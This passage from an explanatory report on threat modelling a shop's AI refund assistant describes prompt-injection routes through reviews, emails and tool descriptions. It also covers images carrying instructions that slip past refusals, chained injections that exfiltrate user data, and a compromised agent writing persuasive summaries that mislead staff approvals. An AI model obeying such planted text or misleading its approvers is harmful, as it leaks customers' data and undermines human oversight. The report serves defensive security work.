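| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one shouldn't have | A customer gets the model to use the refund tool on an order that doesn't qualify |

The categories overlap when the target is a language model. The fake notice is spoofing, and it becomes elevation of privilege once the model obeys it. Microsoft's *The STRIDE Threat Model* (2005) describes elevation of privilege as an attacker getting past all defences and becoming part of the trusted system. The customer with the fake notice doesn't get that far, and only uses the assistant's powers for one tool call at a time. The photo of an intact lamp that the classifier labels "damaged" fits none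 of the six categories well, since the buyer may do as they like with their own photo. A team shouldn't spend long choosing the right label, because the categories are there to help it find threats.

Microsoft (2007) gave its developers a chart showing which of the six questions to ask about each part of a diagram. For outside parties, they ask about spoofing and repudiation. For data flows and stores, they ask about tampering, disclosure and denial of service. For programs, they ask all six. If the shop's diagram has four outside parties, three programs, three stores and twelve flows, the team has to answer about 70 questions. Under the procedure Microsoft (2012) describes, the team asks whether each attack is possible and, if so, picks a control, such as encryption for data that someone could read in transit.

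### Drawing the shop's assistant

The shop wants to protect its money, its customers' addresses and photos, its API key and the budget the key draws on, and the assistant's availability. It also wants to protect its reputation, since the assistant writes to people on its behalf.

The four outside parties are customers, people who write reviews, the payment service and the supplier of a free parcel-tracking tool that the shop plans to add. The three programs are the harness, the photo classifier and the hosted language model. The stores hold the order records, the reviews and emails, and the log. The team asks what an attacker could send in or take out at each point where data crosses a trust boundary.

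| Crossing | What an attacker could send | What an attacker could take |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to harness | A fake notice, an altered photo, a stranger's order number, thousands of messages | Refunds, addresses, free use of the model |
| Reviews and emails to the prompt | Instructions for the model | Data that the model adds to an answer |
| Tracking tool to the prompt | Instructions in the tool's description | Conversations sent along with a parcel number |
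| Hosted model to harness | Tool calls that an injection has caused | Whatever those tools can reach |
| Harness to the customer's browser | Program code or a link in a reply | Data in the address of an image |
| Shop to the hosted service | Requests made with a stolen key | Computing at the shop's expense |
| Log to staff | Nothing directly | Photos and home addresses |

In the fourth row, the harness should treat a tool call as no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy text the model has read, because the model is a confused deputy. This row is the easiest to overlook. The shop chose the model and wrote its system prompt, so a programmer may regard the model's tool calls as the shop's own.

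### Nine threats and their tests

The team condenses its answers into nine threats, including an adversarial input (the doctored photo), direct and indirect prompt injection, API misuse, and some ordinary software flaws.

| Threat | Entry point | Attacker | Harm | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's order | Order number, in the chat or sent straight to the server | Anyone with a login | Names and addresses leak | The database query includes the customer's identity, taken from the login | Log in as one test customer and request 1,000 orders belonging to others. None may come back |
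| Doctored photo | Photo upload | Buyer of an intact lamp | About 45 euros per claim | Checks on the order, a cap of 20 automatic refunds a day, staff review of a random tenth | File 25 claims in a day. The last five must wait for staff |
| Injected refund | Chat window | Customer | Refunds that are too large, too late or paid to the wrong account | The tool accepts only an order number, and code sets the sum and account and checks the date | Call the tool for a year-old order, then with an added sum and account. It must refuse every call |
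| Planted review | Review form | Outsider who never uses the assistant | Customers land on a fake refund site, or their addresses leak | A separate model reduces reviews to ticked categories, and replies show only the shop's own links and images | Plant a harmless outside link and image on a test copy. Neither may reach the browser |
| Stolen key | Website code, a phone app or a leaked file | Thief | Up to $30,240 a day | Key on the server only, alarm at $60, cap at $100 a day | Search the published code for the key. Overspend on a test key, which must set off the alarm and then stop working |
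| Runaway conversations | Chat window | Visitor with a program | A large bill, or no service once the cap is reached | Limits on conversation length and on messages per visitor | Have a script send 200 messages. The server must refuse those over the limit |
| Poisoned tool | Description of the tracking tool | Its supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier | Conversations leak | The harness uses a saved description and sends only parcel numbers | Change the description on a test server. The harness must reject it |
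| Code in a reply | Chat window or review | Outsider | An attacker's program runs in a customer's browser | The website displays replies as plain text | Put a harmless piece of code in a reply. The browser must show it as text |
| Leaked log | Staff login | Intruder or curious employee | Photos and addresses leak | Only complaints staff have access, and the shop deletes entries after 90 days | Log in as a warehouse employee and try to open the log. Look for entries older than 90 days |

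In most of these tests, the tester replaces the hosted model with a short program that always returns the harmful tool call, as if an injection had already succeeded, and checks whether the shop's code refuses it. This requires no clever attack text, and the yes-or-no result stays valid when attackers find better wording. Controls that depend on a model's judgement, such as the one that reads reviews, also need testing with adaptive attacks, which give only a percentage.

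MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has prepared scripts for that second kind of test. They imitate prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and let the tester choose the model (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*).

### Ranking the threats

A simple way to rank threats is to multiply the number of times each is likely to happen in a year by the loss each time. The numbers below are invented, but a team could agree on similar guesses in an afternoon. They are for the assistant with none of the controls in place, at an exchange rate of one dollar to one euro.

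| Threat | Times a year | Loss each time (euros) | Expected loss a year (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's order | 0.2 | 300,000 | 60,000 |
| Doctored photo | 400 | 45 | 18,000 |
| Injected refund | 25 | 500 | 12,500 |
| Planted review | 0.2 | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| Stolen key | 0.2 | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| Code in a reply | 0.05 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Poisoned tool | 0.02 | 200,000 | 4,000 |
| Leaked log | 0.01 | 300,000 | 3,000 |
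| Runaway conversations | 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Such a ranking is fragile. For the planted review, the shop has little basis for its guess of once in five years, because the searches by Google and Unit 42 didn't measure how often agents obeyed planted text.

| How often a planted review succeeds | Expected loss a year (euros) | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 years | 2,000 | Ninth |
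| Once in 5 years | 8,000 | Fourth |
| Once a year | 40,000 | Second |

The threat enters the top three if it succeeds more often than about once in 3.2 years, since 12,500 / 40,000 ≈ 0.31.

OWASP ran into the same difficulty with its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten by raw counts of recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says few successful attacks reach a public database because companies work hard to stop injection. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried it.

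The shop needs to settle which estimate is right only if the answer would change its decision. Suppose blocking outside links and images in replies takes a programmer two days and costs 1,000 euros. If it prevents most of the harm, it pays for itself within a year even at the lowest estimate, so the shop doesn't need a more certain one.

Multiplying also hides the difference between 400 small losses and one that closes the business. A shop with 100,000 euros in the bank can absorb the losses from doctored photos, but it could not pay for a 300,000-euro leak. It should deal with the stranger's order and the leaked log early, although the leaked log ranks eighth in the table.

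### Three design decisions and one accepted risk

To prevent the model from revealing another customer's order, the shop ties the order tool to the customer's login, which always determines whose records the model can read. Emails have no login, so the mail software tries to match the sender's verified address to an order and prompts the sender to log in if it can't. This takes some honest customers an extra minute when they write from a second address.

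To guard against the injected refund, the shop uses code to check the date, enforce the 100-euro limit, and control the amount and the account. The code also blocks a second refund for the same order.

For the doctored photo, the shop keeps automatic refunds, with the daily cap and the random staff checks. It accepts the remaining risk that some customers with a real, recent order will get money back for an undamaged lamp.

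Staff could look at every photo instead. At 20 refunds a day, that means up to 7,300 photos a year. If each takes three minutes and an hour of work costs 30 euros, checking them all costs up to 10,950 euros. If staff recognise one doctored photo in three, they stop a third of the 400 false claims the shop guesses it gets each year. At 45 euros a claim, that saves 6,000 euros, so checking every photo loses money. Checking a tenth costs up to 1,095 euros and saves only about 600, but gives the shop some evidence of whether its guess of 400 is roughly right. The shop's owner should make this decision, and the map should record it with its reasons, so that nobody later mistakes the gap for an oversight.

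### What the catalogues add

A small team knows its own product but not every attack that others have seen, so it can check its threat map against catalogues published by several organisations. These catalogues classify the same attacks differently, as the planted review shows.

| Catalogue | Edition | Sorted by | Where the planted review belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP list for language-model applications | August 2026 | Ten ranked risks | Prompt injection |
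| OWASP list for agents | December 2025 | Ten risks of systems that act | Agent goal hijack |
| MITRE ATLAS | Monthly releases | Attackers' aims and methods | An indirect injection followed by exfiltration |
| NIST AI 100-2 | 2025 | Attackers' goals, access and knowledge | Indirect injection by someone who controls a resource |
| MAESTRO | 2025 | Seven layers of an agent system | The layer for data and retrieval |

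The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) is the quickest to use. According to SC Media, it ranks prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which retrieval systems store text), and improper output handling. Excessive agency, giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth to third. Unbounded consumption, which includes the shop's runaway conversations, rose from tenth to sixth.

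Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), says that expert judgement matches the incident record most clearly on excessive agency. His point supports the shop's decision to restrict the refund tool first, although Zenity sponsors work of this kind and sells protection for agents.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes a threat that the shop's team had missed, in which an agent's confident explanations mislead people into approving harmful actions. The shop's staff approve refunds above 100 euros, and an assistant compromised by prompt injection could write them a persuasive summary of a false claim. The approval screen should therefore show the order record and the customer's own photo before anything the model has written. The entries on messages between agents and on failures that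 spread through automated systems matter little to a shop with one assistant.

ATLAS is much longer and helps more with the likelihood column. The September 2025 edition had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, and it began to grade techniques by the evidence for them (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). A technique is "feasible" if research has shown that it works, "demonstrated" if testers have used it on a realistic system, and "realized" if attackers have used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter report that by May 2026, MITRE's work with companies had produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and users could filter the catalogue by these grades. MITRE (2026) also traced attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find the techniques that attackers depend on, where one control can stop several attacks.

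The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues explains what an attacker must know and control, so it is more useful for understanding an attack than for checking a product. MAESTRO, published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is most useful for systems of many agents. It covers parts that a simple diagram may leave out, such as the software that monitors the agents. In its guidance for machine learning, first published in 2019, Microsoft adds questions about training data to its older method and tells teams to assume that someone may have poisoned the data. Those questions apply more to the shop's photo classifier than to the language model it rents. Microsoft has since published a separate list of ways that agents fail, which draws on OWASP's work, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues.

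A catalogue of AI attacks can't replace the shop's own diagram, because a team that used only the catalogue could miss threats that aren't specific to AI. The shop's most expensive threat, the stranger's order, is an ordinary failure to check permissions. Painting a crack onto a photo is ordinary fraud, which MITRE covers in a separate framework.

### What the law and the standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) requires security against attacks only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against poisoned training data or components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, although an injection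 is an attempt by an outsider to change what a system does.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

| High-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
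| Products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market when the rules take effect is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hiring chatbot like McDonald's Olivia would probably count as high-risk. If its maker launched it in Europe in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design afterwards, Article 15 would not apply to it.

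The shop's assistant is probably not high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list refunds for household goods. The shop still has to protect customers' addresses under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Even for high-risk systems, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of security without setting a figure. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in the provisions and hope their analysis will help those writing the standards. A single required success rate would be hard to set because a better attacker can change the result completely, as happened with Claude Opus 5.

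ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is more specific. ETSI is a European standards body, and this standard, EN 304 223, covers AI systems in general, whether or not they are high-risk. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it in turn. It is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. Under its definitions the shop is both an operator, because it runs the assistant, and a developer, because it built the system around the model. Before launch, the shop would have to:

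- analyse the threats and manage the risks
- give the assistant only the permissions it needs on other systems, and assess the risk of each
- test the system, preferably with independent security testers
- publish a way for outsiders to report flaws
- prepare and test plans for incidents and recovery.

One ETSI provision would change the shop's design. It requires developers to manage the risk from capabilities that a product doesn't use, such as a model's ability to accept several kinds of input when the product needs only one. The shop's classifier already assesses the photos. If the shop stops sending them to the hosted language model, text hidden in a photo can't reach that model.

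ETSI's provision on threat modelling lists data poisoning, model inversion (working out sensitive training data from a model's answers) and membership inference. These attacks mainly concern companies that train models. Indirect prompt injection, probably a greater concern for a shop that rents a model, appears only in the introduction. A team that considered only the listed attacks would map this product's threats poorly.

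ETSI allows operators to accept some risk after weighing it against the cost of a control, as the shop did with its photos. But a developer who can't resolve a threat must tell the operator, who must tell the users.

In the United States, the main federal guidance is voluntary. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023 recommends that organisations identify, measure and manage risks throughout a system's life, and NIST's attack taxonomy defines terms for the attacks. Neither sets a deadline for this work or a test that the shop's assistant would have to pass before release.

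### Changes that reopen the map

ETSI requires developers and operators to deal with new risks whenever they add or change a setting. It also advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. The following changes would make part of the shop's threat map out of date.

| Change | What the team has to look at again |
|---|---|
| The refund limit rises from 100 to 300 euros | With 20 automatic refunds a day, the most the shop can lose in a day rises from 2,000 to 6,000 euros |
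| The assistant starts to remember customers between chats | A planted instruction could outlast the conversation it arrived in |
| The language model starts to see photos | Writing in a picture becomes an entry point for injection |
| The shop adds a tool or a new source of text | The diagram has new flows, and each needs its own questions |
| The provider replaces the model, or a different one answers some requests | Earlier results for resistance to injection no longer apply |
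| The shop lets business customers order for several people | A login no longer identifies one person's orders, so the permission check needs a new rule |

New evidence can also be a reason to revise the threat map. If staff find three doctored photos in their first hundred checks, and they recognise only one doctored photo in three, about 9 per cent of claims may be false, or some 660 of the full 7,300 refunds a year. The expected loss then rises from 18,000 to almost 30,000 euros. Checking every photo would save about 9,900 euros but cost 10,950, so the shop would narrowly keep its decision.

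## Whether threat maps have found the threats in time, 2020 to 2026

The shop's map lists nine threats, but the team can't tell from it which ones are missing. Earlier catalogues, experiments and incidents give some idea of how much people tend to overlook when they map threats.

### What organisations feared in 2020

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations that used machine learning. Most were large, and 22 worked in fields such as finance, health care and security. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on models. Of the 25 that properly answered a question about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones (the paper's introduction gives this as 25 of 28). One security analyst, who was more worried about phishing and malware,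 called attacks on models "futuristic".

The interviewers read out a list of attacks and asked which would hurt most. Ten organisations chose poisoned training data and six chose model theft. Nobody chose an attack through the supply chain or outside software the product depends on. Prompt injection wasn't on the list, because nobody had described it yet. Some customers of hosted models expected the provider to deal with attacks.

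### A catalogue of known attacks

Kumar and colleagues asked for a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, modelled on MITRE's ATT&CK, which covers attacks on ordinary computer networks. Microsoft and MITRE released one in October 2020 with contributions from 11 organisations, as Microsoft announced in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). MITRE later developed it into ATLAS.

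The *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, as it was first called, covered inputs that mislead a model, poisoned data, models with hidden backdoors and the copying of models through an API. It also covered conventional methods such as phishing and stolen accounts. None of its descriptions mentions instructions hidden in text that a model reads. The closest is a general entry on attackers who use "software, data, or commands" to make an internet-facing program misbehave. With hindsight, prompt injection fits that entry, but nothing in it suggested to a team that an email or a product review could carry an attack.

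The matrix warned that it listed only known attacks, and Preamble didn't report prompt injection to OpenAI until about 18 months later, so the omission wasn't careless. By January 2025, ATLAS had an entry for prompt injection, which Microsoft's testers cited in their reports. A team can use a catalogue to avoid repeating other people's mistakes, but not to anticipate a new kind of attack. A diagram might have helped slightly more in 2020, since it would have shown strangers' text entering the same prompt as the developer's instructions, but somebody would still have had to ask what that text could do.

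### How many threats a STRIDE team finds

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured how well people apply STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six kinds of attack. Over three years, 57 master's students worked in teams on the design of an online newspaper system. The researchers used two scores:

precision = correct threats found / all threats reported

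recall = correct threats found / all threats that apply

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41, in 10 teams | 16, in 4 teams |
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Most of the threats the students reported were real, but the students missed about two-thirds of the threats that applied. The third-year system already had login and permission controls, and its diagrams were about three times as large, which may explain the slower work. One team found 53 of 55 threats, while another found 8 of 60. Teams that spent longer didn't find more, and the students seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

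Professionals might do better, although these students had more training than was typical at Microsoft, where it lasted two hours at most. The recall figure may be too high, because the researchers counted missed threats against STRIDE's own catalogue, so threats absent from it, such as prompt injection, could not count as missed.

The exercise did improve the students' designs. Before using STRIDE, all four third-year teams assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards they asked for hard-to-guess passwords and sessions that expire. Four teams are too few to prove much, but their results suggest that an incomplete threat map can still be useful.

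*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reports figures similar to Scandariato's for a comparable version of the method, but cautions against comparing them directly because the conditions differed. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that considers risk earlier, in two industrial case studies. People found threats at the same rate with both methods, but found twice as many high-priority ones with eSTRIDE. A simple count of threats can therefore hide a difference in how many are high-priority, which is what matters most to a small team.

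### Methods made for AI products

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried three newer methods on a real product that uses language models to read customers' emails and write market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications, nine of which applied.

| OWASP risk | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
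|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The AIaaS method dates from 2024, two years after prompt injection became public, and still missed it in a product that reads strangers' emails. The gap on excessive agency may be worse, because none of the three methods would prompt a team to restrict the refund tool in the shop's assistant. None of the methods pointed to the supply chain either, which the organisations in Kumar's interviews had also overlooked.

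The study covered one product, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which risks. Seven members of the product's team read the results, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". The team members hadn't applied the methods themselves, so their approval is weak evidence of whether they would keep using them.

### Maps drafted by language models

Threat modelling is slow, producing two or fewer correct threats an hour, and several groups have tried using language models to do it. The results depend heavily on how they are scored.

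The best result comes from Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They gave two tools diagrams and descriptions of two deliberately flawed applications. Their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5, covered 65 of 70 known flaws. Microsoft's conventional tool covered 39 and missed all ten flaws in the banking application's AI support chat. However, ThreMoLIA's score for the banking application combines two runs, and the researchers didn't count threats that matched no known flaw. They renamed both applications in case they were in GPT-5's training data, but the model may still have recognised them.

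LLM tools have done less well in comparisons with human work. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 maps from six tools with maps by novices and experts. The tools performed poorly, especially at finding the threats that experts had found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (Zelenskiy and Sadovykh, 2025) tested three models on 24 systems with 745 known threats. The models worked quickly and suggested some plausible threats that weren't on the list, but their maps were shallower and less reliable than experts' maps.

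In *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025), which uses 100 cloud system designs, the same model's recall varies widely with the threat framework. GPT-4.1's best recall was 98.7 per cent for STRIDE, 90.0 per cent for an OWASP list and 49.9 per cent for ATT&CK. STRIDE has only six categories, so a long list of threats easily includes all of them. ATT&CK describes specific methods of attack, which are closer to what a programmer needs to know.

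Models also put threats in the wrong category. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) had five models sort threats to 5G phone networks by STRIDE category, and the highest accuracy was 72 per cent. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested eight models in 52 configurations. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement was not consistent or large enough to make them reliable. A wrong label does little harm if the threat is on the list, so these errors matter less than missed threats. Most tests in this area used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

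False threats waste time too, and novices may not recognise them. In a pilot with 41 students, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) found more false positives in the groups that had a language model's advice. All 21 students with that advice accepted the model's first answer. Adam Shostack, on his company's blog, Shostack + Friends, criticises a model-written threat map as "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". He objects partly because the map starts with assets and attackers instead of his own four questions, but the students' behaviour supports his worry about non-experts. A small team would probably do better to draw its own map first and then ask a model what is missing.

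### What attacking a running product finds

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned, including some findings that would be hard to see in a diagram.

One product processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common free program. An attacker could upload a crafted video file that made the server send requests to internal systems. A diagram would show a box for video processing, but probably not the FFmpeg version. Updating FFmpeg and cutting it off from the network fixed the flaw.

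In another test, a model that accepted both text and images usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image. It took a test to find that the image input was much weaker, because a diagram would show only that the model had two inputs.

In a third case, the team combined several weaknesses. It used prompt injections in a language that is rare in training data to find the product's internal functions. An injection in outside material then made the model write a script that called those functions and, when run, sent out private user data. A threat map might list each weakness separately and rate them all as minor.

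Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report which of these products had threat maps or how many flaws the maps had missed, so their cases show what testing can add, but not how often it does so. The red team also plans much as a mapping team does, starting with the possible harm and working back to the ways an attacker could cause it.

### Three incidents looked at again

Would a threat map drawn from the design have shown the flaws behind EchoLeak, the McHire chatbot and the forged clicks in Claude for Chrome? The answers below are inferred from the published accounts, not taken from a study. Flaws look obvious once explained, so a fair test allows only questions that a team would routinely ask about a design without knowing the attack.

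For EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, a diagram of the product would have shown outside emails and private files entering the same prompt, and answers that could load images from the web. Asking how data could leave would have revealed the threat. Microsoft had almost certainly asked, because it already had safeguards in place, but it took an attack to find the holes in them. The diagram would not have shown the gap in the link filter. The approved Teams service is a borderline case, because a team would have noticed the problem only by examining what every approved site could do.

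**The hiring chatbot.** Teams routinely ask of any store of personal data whether one caller can read another person's record, and that question leads directly to the missing permission check. A team can still miss the flaw. Microsoft's tool failed to find one of exactly this type in one of the test applications used by Adamov and colleagues. The forgotten test account would probably not have appeared in a drawing of the design, but a list of active accounts would have included it.

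For the forged clicks, the standard spoofing question is who can send a command. The team's answer depends on whether it includes other browser extensions on its threat map, and these are easy to leave out because they aren't part of the product. Leaving them out would have been understandable before LayerX's report in April 2026, but after that the team could have known to add them. A revised map should then have shown that Anthropic's first repair still let other extensions send commands.

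These cases can't show how often maps succeed, because all three became known through a failure. When a map leads a team to remove a flaw before launch, there is usually no incident to study.

### Early mapping and unpredictable models

The usual argument for threat modelling is that a team can find problems before they become expensive to fix. Adamov and colleagues repeat this argument without giving cost figures. Before launch, a programmer can add the customer's identity to the shop's order query in minutes. After a leak, the shop also has to work out whose addresses got out and tell those customers. The argument is strongest for decisions that other code builds on, such as what a tool may do and whose permissions it uses.

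The objection is that a diagram can't show how a model will behave. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of instructions written in base64, which a small model may fail to decode but a larger one may decode and follow. If the shop's provider replaces the model with a more capable one, a new attack may start to work even though the diagram hasn't changed.

But a team can limit the damage without predicting the model's behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, including any private information in its prompt. The team can then map what that output could reach. Most of the shop's tests are already based on this assumption.

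This approach works less well when the assistant's words themselves cause the harm. If the assistant gives a customer false advice about a dangerous lamp, no permission check will stop it. If the shop assumed the worst of every answer, it would have to switch off the chat. It therefore needs to know how often bad answers occur, which it can learn only by testing the running product.

Kumar and colleagues divided the work similarly in 2020, using threat modelling to judge how much harm an attack could do and red teaming to judge how likely it is. Testing is also incomplete, because testers find only the flaws their attacks reach. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair.

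### No count of incidents avoided

These studies measured how many threats were listed, how many known flaws were covered or what users thought, but none measured how many incidents threat modelling prevents. Scandariato and colleagues noted that Microsoft had never published figures on STRIDE's effectiveness.

The closest evidence is about Microsoft's secure development process, of which threat modelling is only one part. According to Kumar and colleagues, after Microsoft introduced the process, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45 per cent between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91 per cent between two versions of its database software. Other changes between these products may explain part of the fall, and the figures count reported vulnerabilities rather than incidents.

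A direct test would need many similar products, with threat maps made for a randomly chosen half. If 5 per cent of products without a map had a serious incident each year and a map halved the risk, researchers would need about 900 products in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year. Companies would also have to notice and report their incidents.
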